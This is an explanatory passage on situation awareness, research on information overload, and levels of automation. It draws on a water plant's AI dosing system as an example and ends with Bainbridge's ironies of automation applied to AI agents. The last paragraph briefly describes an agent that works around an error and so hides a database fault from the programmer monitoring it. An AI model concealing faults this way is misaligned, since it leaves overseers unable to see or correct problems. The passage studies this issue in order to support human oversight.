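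Green and colleagues also propose scoring the reports that people already make, which avoids interrupting them. Commanders tell soldiers which facts to look out for, so testers could measure how many of those facts the soldiers report, how accurately and how fast. Green and colleagues stress that the idea is untested. A water plant could try it with shift handovers. If the outgoing operator's notes mention the rain but not the falling chlorine, the supervisor learns that the operator may have missed the drop, which no alarm would have shown. A colleague can also ask a question during an ordinary phone call ("How long can you hold the dose where it is?"), although the operator can check her screens before answering.

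Operators' knowledge of the AI system itself is harder to test because they need to know both its current state and how it works. A SAGAT question can cover the current state, such as the age of the system's river reading. One way to test an operator's mental model of how the system works is to ask her to predict what dose it will recommend if the river turns muddy or if the river sensor fails. Researchers also use interviews, trust rating scales, and questionnaires on whether an explanation felt satisfactory. In 2022 the National Academies committee warned that such methods were multiplying and that researchers had yet to establish their reliability and validity. The rating scales share SART's weakness, because an operator can rate her trust in the dosing system at six out of seven without knowing what it does when the river sensor fails.

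## Whether better awareness and more information improve decisions

Designers and trainers try to raise operators' awareness because they assume that people who understand a situation better make better decisions. If they are right, a new screen that raises SAGAT scores at the water plant should also lead to better chlorine doses. Researchers have tested this assumption by comparing people's awareness scores with their performance, and by giving people more information to see whether their decisions improve.

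### How closely awareness and performance go together

Bakdash and five colleagues (2021) collected 678 associations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, which used ten different measures of awareness. Expressed as correlations, the associations averaged 0.26, where 0 means two scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other, which here is 0.26 × 0.26, or about 7%. In a group of 100 operators, if awareness and performance were unrelated, about 25 of the 50 most aware would also be among the 50 best performers. With a correlation of 0.26, about 29 would be, assuming that both scores follow a bell curve.

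Individual effects varied widely around this average, with a plausible range of −0.15 to 0.60. At the top of that range, about 35 of the 50 most aware operators would be among the best performers. At the bottom, only 23 would be, so the more aware operators would do slightly worse than the rest. The average therefore poorly predicts what will happen in a particular control room. Bakdash and his colleagues conclude that measures that improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and that the main theories may need revision.

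### The dispute over which results to count

Endsley's meta-analysis of 243 studies gives a much higher average correlation between awareness and performance, 0.46. This means the two share about 21% of their variation, three times as much as in Bakdash's analysis. Most of the difference comes from a decision about which correlations to count.

Papers on awareness usually report several correlations. A study at the water plant might compare the operators' scores at each of the three levels of awareness with how well they controlled the chlorine and how well they kept the tank filled, which makes six correlations. Endsley gave a paper full marks for showing that awareness predicts performance if at least one correlation was positive and statistically significant, and half marks if its best result narrowly missed significance. She then averaged only the correlations that had passed one of these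 tests, because "not all SA is relevant to all performance measures". Knowing the tank level helps an operator keep the tank full but may not help her choose a chlorine dose, so a weak correlation between that knowledge and chlorine control would not count against the theory.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, object that this method uses the results to decide which results are relevant. They re-analysed 38 of the 46 papers that Endsley had used to study the link between situation awareness and performance, and averaged all 241 correlations that those papers reported in detail. The average was 0.29, compared with Endsley's 0.46. Keeping only the statistically significant correlations would have discarded 124 of the 241, and 92% of all 241 were below Endsley's average.

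The filter raises the figure. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant on Endsley's one-sided test and about 0.27 to count as a near miss, so the average from such a paper cannot be lower than 0.27, whatever the true correlation is. Giving full marks for a single significant result also makes a high score easy to get. If the true correlation is 0.29, one test with 24 people has a 41% chance of detecting it, but the chance that at least one of three tests detects it is 1 − 0.59³, or 79%. Even if awareness and performance were unrelated, a paper with ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of at least one significant result.

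Bakdash and colleagues point out weaknesses in the lower figure of 0.29 too. They found 139 further results, in 14 papers, that the original researchers had either left out or described only as "not significant". They could not include these results, so 0.29 is probably too high. Ten papers had also treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. One of these had 10 participants but tested a correlation of 0.32 as though it had 54 separate observations.

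In *Human factors and ergonomics*, Endsley and Sasangohar (2025) reply briefly to Bakdash as part of a wider defence of their profession. They write that Bakdash's work fails to account for the logical links between particular aspects of awareness and particular aspects of performance. They repeat that 89% of studies with objective measures found awareness to be predictive, with an average correlation of 0.46. They do not answer the objection about selecting results by significance. Bakdash is right on that point, so 0.46 is too high as an estimate of the typical correlation.

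Endsley's argument about relevance is still sound, because an average over every pairing of awareness and performance measures includes some that nobody should expect to be related. A problem arises when researchers decide which pairings are relevant after seeing the results. They can avoid this by writing down beforehand which questions bear on which decisions, and reporting all of those correlations, including weak ones.

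*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis in *Ergonomics*, covers 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, with 265 effects. It found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. Researchers usually call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate, so that description fits Bakdash's figures better than Endsley's. However, many of the 265 effects concern the factors that influence awareness, so the evidence on performance is more limited than the total suggests. Of these factors, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness.

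### A curve instead of a straight line

An ordinary correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data, so it will understate the link if awareness helps a great deal up to a point and very little beyond it. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) found this pattern among 39 qualified fighter pilots in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*.

The pilots flew simulated missions in groups of four against computer-controlled aircraft. The experimenters made it easier or harder to keep track of the enemy by changing the datalink, which sends pilots digital information from one another and from a controller on the ground. In some missions it worked fully, in others it connected only the four aircraft, and in the rest it was switched off and the pilots had to share everything by radio. Afterwards an instructor replayed each mission, paused at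 the critical moments and worked out what each pilot had perceived, understood and expected. The score for each item was the number of pilots, from 0 to 4, who had it right. The averages per mission were as follows.

| Datalink | Awareness score (0 to 4) | Own aircraft lost | Enemy aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully working | 3.54 | 0.40 | 6.40 |
| Between the four aircraft only | 2.58 | 0.70 | 5.53 |
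| Switched off | 1.72 | 0.97 | 5.57 |

Within each condition, groups with better awareness lost fewer aircraft, but the benefit shrank as awareness rose. For the partly working datalink, the curve that Mansikka and colleagues fitted predicts about 1.6 losses per mission at an awareness score of 2, 0.16 at 3, and 0.08 at 3.5. With the datalink fully working, the same kind of curve accounted for 86% of the variation in losses. Mansikka and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found weak correlations because they looked for a straight-line relationship.

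The suggestion is reasonable, but the study probably exaggerates the strength of the link. The instructors rated the pilots' awareness after seeing who was shot down, which could have influenced their ratings. Only 15 groups took part, and some of the 39 pilots must have flown in more than one, because the groups had 60 seats in total. At least part of the flattening also has a simpler cause, since a group cannot lose fewer than zero aircraft. In a harder mission, extra awareness might keep helping up to a higher level.

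The number of enemy aircraft shot down was related to awareness only when the datalink worked fully, and even then less closely than the pilots' own losses were. The pilots had time at the start of each mission to find the enemy with their own radar and fire, so the datalink made little difference to those first shots. After they turned away to escape incoming missiles, pilots without a datalink had to rebuild their picture of the situation at short range, while the enemy could fire at once. Awareness mattered most for survival, and an experiment that counted only enemy losses would have found that it had little effect.

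### Why the link may look weaker than it is

The questions in an awareness test may have little to do with the decision that the experimenter scores. Suppose that a test at the water plant has 12 questions whose scores are uncorrelated with one another. Only three bear on the chlorine dose, and each of those correlates 0.25 with how well operators choose the dose. A score based on those three would correlate 0.43 with performance, but a score based on all 12 would correlate only 0.22, because the other nine add unrelated variation. Moens and colleagues warn that the validity of SAGAT depends on the quality of its questions, and that published studies may have better questions than tests in everyday practice.

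Measurement error also lowers correlations. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people and not noise, such as lucky guesses or an unusually easy run. Noise spreads the scores out without making awareness and performance move together, so the correlation shrinks:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of awareness score) × √(reliability of performance score)

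The correction for attenuation reverses this formula to estimate the true correlation. The review *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* lists reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.76 for two versions of SAGAT. If we use the lower one and assume a reliability of 0.81 for the performance score, dividing Bakdash's average by the square roots of both gives 0.26 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9), or 0.36, which means about 13% shared variation instead of 7%. If performance came from one short run, its reliability might be only 0.49, and the corrected figure would be 0.26 ÷ (0.8 × 0.7), or 0.46. The match with Endsley's average is a coincidence and does not support it, since she averaged uncorrected correlations.

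The correction is easy to misuse, because a low enough reliability will turn any weak correlation into a strong one. The reviewers rated the evidence for both SAGAT figures as very low in quality. Both figures also depend on agreement between the answers to different questions, which need not be high in a sound SAGAT test. If SAGAT's reliability is above 0.64, the correction overstates the correlation. The corrected figure also describes the link between perfect measurements, so a manager predicting performance from real test scores has to use the uncorrected one.

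Performance also depends on skill and luck. In the sports research that Moens and colleagues summarise, SAGAT scores did not significantly predict athletes' performance, perhaps because strength and speed matter so much. Building awareness also takes time. In an early experiment with a simulated civilian command post, which Mansikka and colleagues describe, teams that spent too long building their awareness took time away from acting. This could explain some of the negative correlations in Bakdash's range.

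In Endsley's model, awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it, and a useful increase in likelihood can look small as a correlation. For example, if 80 of 100 operators who understand the situation choose the right dose, and 56 of 100 who do not understand it do so, the correlation is 0.26, which means that understanding explains about 7% of the variation in correct choices. Yet the operators who do not understand would choose 44 wrong doses, compared with 20 among those who do, which is a large difference for a town's drinking water.

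The same reasoning can protect a theory from any evidence, because someone who believes in it can attribute every weak result to bad questions, noise or chance. Bakdash and colleagues raise this worry about theories of situation awareness in general. Researchers can address this problem by predicting, before an experiment, roughly how much performance should improve when operators know a specific fact, and by accepting a smaller improvement as evidence against the theory.

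### When more information does not help

Designers often try to raise awareness by supplying more information, but information overload sets in when people receive more than they can use in the time they have. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and their collaborators tested whether this happens even when every additional item is relevant to the decision.

In the first experiment, 24 civilian employees of the laboratory each searched a map of 14 by 14 squares for hidden targets, using four units that could travel to any square. A new target appeared every 15 seconds and stayed in place until a unit reached it. Participants received text reports such as "target 1 sighted at D2". Half of the reports were correct, and the other half were wrong by exactly one square up, down, left or right. Participants received one, five or nine reports about each target, depending on the block of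 trials.

Extra reports were valuable because people could combine them. If one report placed a target at C7 and another placed it at C9, the target had to be at C8, the only square within one step of both. All the reports stayed on the screen, so nobody had to memorise them. Even so, participants took an average of 19.1 seconds to capture a target with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine. The differences were not statistically significant.

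The researchers tested whether the additional reports had any practical value, since they might, for instance, have arrived too late. They wrote a program, called an ideal observer, that received the same reports at the same moments and combined them perfectly. It sent a unit towards the first reported square, updated its estimate with each new report, and redirected the unit when the reports showed that the target was elsewhere. The program was much faster with five or nine reports than with one, but only a little faster with nine than with five. The additional reports were therefore useful, but people failed to benefit from them.

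Participants were probably limited by the work of combining the reports while new targets kept appearing. With only 24 participants, the experiment could not rule out a small benefit or a small harm from extra reports, but it does show that people under time pressure do not automatically turn relevant information into better decisions. The result also suggests letting a machine combine the reports, although this creates new problems if the machine makes mistakes.

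### Sharing everything, and believing the wrong source

The second experiment used 28 pairs of students. One student in each pair read the reports and marked likely target locations on the map, and the other moved the units. In half the pairs, each student saw only the information for their own role, and in the other half both students saw everything. Partners could send each other typed messages.

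Pairs who shared all the information were no faster than the other pairs. They rated their own awareness lower (3.04 against 3.32 on a four-point scale) and trusted their partners less (3.42 against 3.76). The researchers suggest that people who can see their partner's information start to second-guess their partner. In some of these pairs, the student who moved the units sometimes acted well before the partner had marked a target and sometimes long afterwards. Pairs with such uneven timing took longer to capture targets.

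The students rated themselves on a questionnaire, and self-ratings largely reflect confidence, so the lower ratings do not show that they knew less. Students who saw more may have realised how much they were missing. That explanation would fit the finding that pairs who shared everything were not significantly slower. A freeze test would have shown whether the students actually knew less.

The researchers also varied what the pairs were told about their sources. Each target came with two reports from source A and two from source B. One source was correct 90% of the time and the other 10%. In one round the screen labeled each source with its correct reliability, in another it swapped the two labels, and in a third it showed no labels. Pairs captured a target in an average of 11.2 seconds with correct labels, 13.2 seconds with no labels and 17.0 seconds with swapped labels. Swapped labels made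 them significantly slower than correct labels or no labels, but the difference between correct labels and no labels was not statistically significant. Students also rated their awareness lower with swapped labels than with correct ones.

A display that wrongly indicates how reliable information is can do more damage than one that gives no indication. If the water plant's screen marked the dead river sensor as "high confidence", the operator would be worse off than with no label, because without one she might at least wonder whether to trust the sensor.

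### Choosing how much to look at

People can also make worse decisions when they choose how much information to see. Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn (2009) asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Everyone received the expected overnight temperature. Some also received one other kind of information, such as the probability of freezing, while others could request any or all of the other kinds. Participants who could choose made worse decisions than those given a fixed selection. Most of them requested several kinds of information, although many narrowed their requests as they learned which kinds helped.

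Chewning and Harrell (1990) found that people differ in how they cope with more information. Participants used four, six or eight pieces of information about a company to predict whether it would get into financial trouble. About a third showed signs of overload, ignoring some of the information and making less consistent predictions. An average over all participants can hide a group like this, so an evaluator at the water plant should look at each operator's results as well as the mean.

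A tool that organises the search for information can make decisions more accurate but slower. In a preliminary study for *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026), participants who faced too much information could consult a conversational assistant called SERA. They decided more accurately with it than without help, and benefited most when the information came in random order. They also took longer and looked at more information, especially when the assistant repeated the details word for word, which led many people to keep searching longer than they needed to. Summaries of the main point seemed to reduce this. Slower but more accurate decisions might suit the water operator, who had 20 minutes to raise the dose on the wet afternoon, but they would not suit a fighter pilot with a missile approaching.

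### Which causal claims the evidence supports

In the meta-analyses, people with higher awareness scores tend to perform somewhat better, but these correlations do not show that awareness caused the better performance. Experience improves both, so an experienced operator would score higher on a SAGAT test and choose better doses even if the facts in the test played no part in the choice. Good performance can also make it easier to stay aware, since a pilot who has avoided attack has more time to look at the displays than one who is dodging missiles.

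Experiments in which researchers change the equipment allow a stronger claim about cause. Mansikka and colleagues varied the datalink, and both awareness and aircraft losses changed. Because they randomized the order of the conditions, the datalink very likely caused both changes. But this does not show that greater awareness reduced the losses, since a datalink may help pilots in other ways, for example by freeing the radio for other messages.

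The false labels come closer to testing awareness directly, because the reports were equally good in every round and the researchers changed only what people believed about the sources. Performance then fell, which is good evidence that a false picture of a situation can cause worse decisions, at least among students doing a simple task. The evidence that a fuller picture improves decisions is weaker, because extra reports and shared screens produced no measurable benefit.

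The water plant could run a similar test in a simulator. In a wet-afternoon scenario, the experimenter tells a random half of the operators that the water is using up more chlorine than it was an hour ago, and tells the other half something true but irrelevant, such as the number of spare filters in stock. If the first group raises the dose sooner, knowing about the increase improves the decision, and a screen that makes it easy to notice is worth building. If the two groups do equally well, either most operators already knew, which a SAGAT question can check, or the decision depends on something else.

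When the screen is ready, the plant should compare both doses and SAGAT scores with and without it. If both improve, the manager has reason to keep the screen, even without proof that better awareness caused the better doses. The manager still cannot judge the next screen by SAGAT scores alone, because a similar rise in awareness from a different design may not improve decisions.

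## Choosing what to automate and how far

The manager of the water plant can change the operators' job as well as their screens. The AI system recommends a chlorine dose, and the operator accepts or changes it. The manager could limit the system to displaying trends, or let it set every dose itself. Automating more reduces the operators' work on an ordinary day, but they may then know less about the water when the system is wrong.

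### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers often regard operators as unreliable, automate as much of the work as they can, and leave operators the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate. These include watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

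Studies of people keeping watch found that even highly motivated people cannot usefully monitor a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm is therefore needed to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants tried to hold operators' attention by making them log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

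Checking the machine's decisions is also hard. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator doesn't have time to check each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator's judgement is also a poor way to check the result.

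Taking over from automation requires skill and knowledge that people acquire by doing the work. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Skill fades without use, so an operator who has only watched for years may control the plant like a beginner when something has gone wrong and the work is harder than usual. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

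Bainbridge added that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. The most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may therefore require the most operator training. She based her argument on earlier studies and reported no new experiment. She also acknowledged that operators who deal with frequent alarms keep in practice, so the argument applies most strongly to automation that almost always works.

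### How awareness falls

Operators monitor less when their machine is reliable. After a hundred correct recommendations in a row, the water operator has little reason to open the outlet trend, so she spends the time on the tank or the paperwork. She then misses readings she would once have seen, which is a loss of level 1 situation awareness. It is hard to call this foolish, because she would have learned nothing new by checking on any of those hundred occasions.

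She can also look at every reading and still understand less. To choose a dose herself on the wet afternoon, she would have to compare the chlorine going in with what is left at the outlet, and she would find that the water was using up more than before. She can accept a recommended dose without making that comparison. People also remember what they work out for themselves better than what they only read. This shift from active to passive processing mostly harms levels 2 and 3.

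Automation also changes the feedback that operators get. An operator who clicks on a screen can't feel a valve stick, as she could when turning it by hand. Bainbridge described a subtler loss, in which an automatic controller hides a fault by correcting for it. Suppose the plant's chlorine pump is slowly clogging. An operator who sets the dose by hand has to turn it up three times in one shift and starts to wonder why. An automatic controller turns the pump up without her, and the outlet reading stays at 0.8 until the pump reaches its maximum and the chlorine drops fast. Skraaning and Jamieson, who run experiments in simulated nuclear control rooms, list Air Transat flight 236, which leaked its fuel over the Atlantic in 2001, as a real case of this masking.

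These losses need different remedies. A reminder to check the trend helps an operator who has stopped looking, but not one who looks at it without working out what it means. A reminder is also not much help with the clogged pump, where the display has to show how hard the controller is working as well as the result.

### Levels, stages and degrees

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale of automation in 1978, for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Here are its ten levels, applied to the chlorine dose.

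| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the operator works out the dose and sets it |
| 2 | Lists all the possible doses |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one dose |
| 5 | Suggests one dose and sets it if the operator approves |
| 6 | Sets the dose unless the operator objects within a fixed time |
| 7 | Sets the dose and always reports it afterwards |
| 8 | Sets the dose and reports it if the operator asks |
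| 9 | Sets the dose and reports it only if its own rules call for a report |
| 10 | Sets the dose and accepts no input from the operator |

The plant's system is at level 5. Moving it to level 6 would reverse what happens when the operator does nothing, although she can stop any dose at either level. If she is busy on the phone, the old dose keeps running at level 5, while the recommended dose takes effect at level 6. Which level is safer depends on whether the old dose or the recommended one is more often wrong.

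This scale mainly covers choosing an action and carrying it out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave each of the four stages, from gathering information to acting, its own level in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. A system might read the sensors and forecast chlorine use with no human help, suggest a dose at level 4, and leave the operator to set it. In their method, the designer chooses the level for each stage by asking first how it would affect the operators' workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do.

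Researchers compare whole systems by degree of automation, which combines stage and authority, but they cannot rank every pair. For example, they cannot say whether a system that forecasts chlorine use by itself but never suggests a dose has a higher degree than one that shows raw readings and suggests a dose.

### Experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect of operator control in a simulated navigation task. Participants worked with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts, at one of five levels of automation. The system gave no help, made recommendations, acted with the participant's consent, acted unless the participant vetoed it, or did everything. Then it failed, and participants had to decide alone.

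Participants with lower awareness took longer to decide after the failure. *Lessons Lost*, a review of automation in aviation by the American research organisation MITRE, reports that the share of correct responses was highest under manual control and lowest under full automation. People who had worked with the automation could still report the data, but they had a weaker grasp of what the data meant, which is level 2 awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. This fits the result, because people who had just stopped looking would have missed the data as well. They also found that awareness depended heavily on how much control the participant kept.

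*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports a later experiment that separated the functions a machine can take over. Thirty people ran a simulated control task in which the person, the machine or both monitored displays, generated options, selected one and carried it out. The automation failed several times. While it worked, performance improved most when the machine carried out the actions. After a failure, people recovered worse if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Performance was significantly poorer when person and machine generated options jointly than when either did so alone.

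Unexpectedly, participants had higher awareness and lower workload when the machine selected the option, although performance barely improved. Endsley has since explained that a machine that takes over decisions can free people to take in more information, at least initially, but that this benefit disappears when other tasks compete for their attention. At the water plant, the operator's awareness would therefore depend partly on what the manager asks her to do with the time saved.

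*Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, a dissertation at Texas Tech University, tests more directly whether automation worsens recovery by lowering awareness. Its 72 participants controlled simulated air traffic with a collision detector that automated one of the four stages. When the detector became unreliable, participants whose detector only gathered information spotted collisions faster than those with automation at later stages. Differences in awareness of the aircraft's altitude and destination statistically accounted for the slower detection. The analysis cannot rule out another cause that both lowered awareness and slowed detection, but the result fits Bainbridge's argument well.

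Most of these experiments did not use professionals, but *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance (2014)* describes one with 12 professional pilots. They tracked targets more accurately with partial or full automation than by hand. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided when to release the weapon. The pilots responded to a monitoring task more slowly with full automation than with partial, so leaving the final decision to them kept most of the benefit of automation and some of their alertness. Twelve pilots are too few to say how large the difference would be elsewhere.

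### Combining 18 experiments

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare automation to trees, which fall harder the taller they are. As the degree of automation rises, people and machines perform better together while the automation works, and worse when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues had tested this general pattern in 2014 in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

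Few of those experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rankings. Within each experiment, it ranked the versions by degree of automation, with manual control lowest. It then ranked them by their results, treating two versions as tied when the difference between them was not statistically significant. It used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how well the two rankings agreed.

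Suppose the water plant compares manual dosing, a trend display, a recommended dose and an automatic dose. These four versions make six pairs. If the more automated version controls chlorine better in five pairs and worse in one, tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Ties make the divisor smaller. Endsley and Kiris tested five levels of automation, which make ten pairs, and their experiment has a tau of −0.84 for awareness. Ranking manual control best and full automation worst, with the three middle levels tied, would give this figure. Three pairs would be ties and awareness would be worse with more automation in the other seven, so tau would be −7 ÷ √(10 × 7).

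The averages over all the experiments that measured each outcome were as follows.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance after a return to manual control | 9 | −0.337 |
| Awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.242 |

More automation generally went with better routine performance and less work, but poorer recovery and awareness. The analysts found no middle level that avoided this trade-off, contrary to earlier hopes.

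The evidence for the costs is much weaker than the evidence for the benefit. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. One of the five was unpublished at the time and had the lowest possible value, −1. Without it, the average shrinks to −0.22, and the chance of getting a result at least this negative if there were no effect rises from about 5% to about 10%.

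The meta-analysis also counted indirect signs as loss of awareness, such as following the machine's wrong advice. People may do that for other reasons, and such an error is also a kind of failure performance, so the two negative results in the table are not fully independent. The meta-analysis also included self-ratings such as SART, which tend to rise when a machine lightens the work and would therefore hide some real losses. Tau also ignores the size of an effect. An experiment with only two versions can only score −1, 0 or 1, and a small experiment that misses a real difference scores 0.

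Six of the experiments compared automation that analysed information with automation that also selected actions. In these, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The analysts concluded that the greatest danger comes when automation starts to select actions, and advised that operators who may have to take over should keep some part in selecting and carrying out actions.

This is the most useful design rule in the literature, but the evidence for it is fragile. Only two of the six experiments measured a return to manual control, and Onnasch and Manzey, who worked on the meta-analysis, co-wrote both. In the air traffic dissertation, people detected collisions better when information gathering was automated than when later stages, including analysis, were. Endsley and Kaber found that recovery suffered when people no longer carried out the actions. The rule is a sensible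 default for the water plant, but automation that stops short of recommending a dose may still do harm.

### The objection from nuclear control rooms

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning singled out the four experiments that instead used military personnel, air traffic controllers or airline pilots. Routine performance improved with automation in one, worsened in one and did not change in two. The three that measured awareness found no effect on it. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that the model may predict how students perform after a few hours of training but be of little use for understanding complex work.

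Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, presents their own evidence, mostly from a research simulator in Norway. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the recordings for moments when a crew was out of the loop and found 17 probable cases, but experts who examined these did not find the expected losses in performance. In another study, the researchers tried to calculate how automated each of six realistic scenarios was from the number and duration of automatic and manual actions, but almost any ranking was possible, depending on the formula.

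*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the main test. Eight licensed reactor crews worked through procedures with four degrees of automation. Each scenario began with a roughly half-hour test of the pressure relief system, during which one valve stuck open. Later disturbances made the stuck valve dangerous, and the crew had to close a second valve to stop the reactor from losing coolant. With more automation, the crews responded to the failure no more slowly, their workload did not change, and their situation awareness rose.

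Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The valve failed, but the automated procedure system did not break down or give wrong advice, and a machine that helps people manage faults might well improve their response to a fault elsewhere. The study also did not measure routine performance. To measure awareness, the researchers had operators rate the importance of various readings after the scenario and compared the ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues doubted this measure because an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

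That last point is persuasive, because the questionnaire tests something closer to a mental model than to awareness of the current situation. The rise in awareness is therefore weak evidence. The statistical test also seems to treat about 22 operators as independent cases, although members of a crew go through the same events. Skraaning and Jamieson reply, with some justification, that the meta-analysis defined awareness just as broadly.

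Skraaning and Jamieson have a stronger case on performance. Endsley, who joined the critics in 2024, argued that eight crews were far too few to detect a difference. But the researchers had already added data from two more scenarios, and the effects of automation on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70). They calculated that the larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect, though that figure depends on the effect size assumed. Endsley also considered the stuck valve a fair example of what goes wrong in practice. Operators did report more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased, which supports the critics, but Skraaning and Jamieson think unfamiliar equipment could be the reason.

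David Kaber, who had run several of the early experiments with Endsley, took a middle position. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he accepts that results on levels of automation are inconsistent, but thinks designers should keep using the levels until researchers have something better, and he wants more detailed models. Jamieson and Skraaning see no reason to expect that more detail would improve the models' predictions. They note that several airlines dropped policies based on fixed levels because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that do not fit an ordered set of levels. Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that a simpler or a more elaborate version of the trade-off model could answer some of Kaber's concerns.

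Which side of the dispute applies to the water plant depends on what fails. If a pump breaks while the AI system works correctly, the nuclear results suggest that more automation does not necessarily worsen the operator's response. If the AI system is wrong because its river sensor has died, the nuclear experiment provides little evidence, and the laboratory studies are the best available. A simulator test at the plant should include both kinds of failure.

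### A break-even calculation

How far automation pays depends on how often it fails. Suppose the manager compares the present system, in which the operator approves each dose, with one that sets the dose itself. The fuller automation saves 1 unit of cost on every decision that goes normally. When it is wrong, the operator notices later and recovers more slowly, so each failure costs 1,500 units more than it would have under the present system. If p is the probability that a decision fails, the average gain per decision is

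gain = (1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,500

The gain is zero when p is 1 in 1,501, so fuller automation gives a net gain only if it fails less often than about once in 1,500 decisions. The plant makes a dosing decision every ten minutes, or 144 a day, so 1,500 decisions take a little over ten days. By this arithmetic, fuller automation is worthwhile if the system fails once a month but not if it fails once a week.

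With more than two designs, the best choice can change as reliability improves. Suppose that, compared with manual dosing, a trend display saves 0.6 units per routine decision and makes each failure 100 units worse, while automatic dosing saves 1.6 units and makes each failure 1,600 units worse. The average gain per decision over manual dosing is then as follows.

| Failure rate | Trend display | Automatic dose |
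|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −0.41 | −14.42 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.58 | 1.28 |

Manual dosing is best in the top row, the trend display in the middle row and automatic dosing in the bottom one.

The manager rarely knows the failure rate that well. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 1,500, the plant would need about 4,500 decisions in a row without a failure, which takes a month. Even then, the result applies only if later months are similar, and a dry month is weak evidence of how often failures will happen when the river floods.

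Each failure also does more damage as failures become rarer, because operators check a machine less as it becomes more reliable. Suppose an improved system fails once in 3,000 decisions instead of once in 1,000, but operators are now so unused to failures that each one causes an extra loss of 4,000 units instead of 1,500. The automation still loses about 0.33 units per decision, compared with 0.50 before. If the extra loss per failure had stayed at 1,500 units, the automation would now gain about 0.50 units per decision, so reduced vigilance has cancelled most of the benefit of tripling the reliability.

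Averages are a poor guide to how far to automate when a single failure could poison a town. Bainbridge argued that if a failure can develop within seconds, too fast for anyone to take over, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She also argued that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

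### Changing the division of work over time

Designers can use adaptive automation, in which the machine's share of the work changes during the job, on a schedule or in response to events or the operator's workload. Bainbridge suggested a simple version in which operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift.

In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) had participants run a simulated control task while monitoring a second one. The main task was automated at a low, intermediate or high level for 20, 40 or 60% of the time, and participants controlled it manually for the rest. The level of automation mostly determined performance and awareness on the main task, while the share of time it was active mostly determined perceived workload on that task and how well participants monitored the second one.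 Low-level automation gave the best performance. Intermediate levels improved awareness but did not improve performance or reduce workload.

The benefits of the best level of automation and the best schedule did not simply add up, either. Participants monitored the second task best when the automation ran 60% of the time, but the advantage of low-level automation on the main task did not appear at that setting. A plant that wants to alternate manual and automatic dosing therefore has to test the combination of level and schedule it intends to use.

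### What carries over to AI systems

Bainbridge's argument does not depend on the kind of machine. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post by a practitioner, applies it to office work in which AI agents do the job while a person monitors them and steps in if something goes wrong. The post is an opinion piece, not a study, but the parallel is close. The programmer whose agent is moving customer records has long stretches with no decisions to make. The agent also produces changes faster than the programmer can read them. If the agent works around an error, it can hide a fault in the database, much as the chlorine controller hid the clogged pump.

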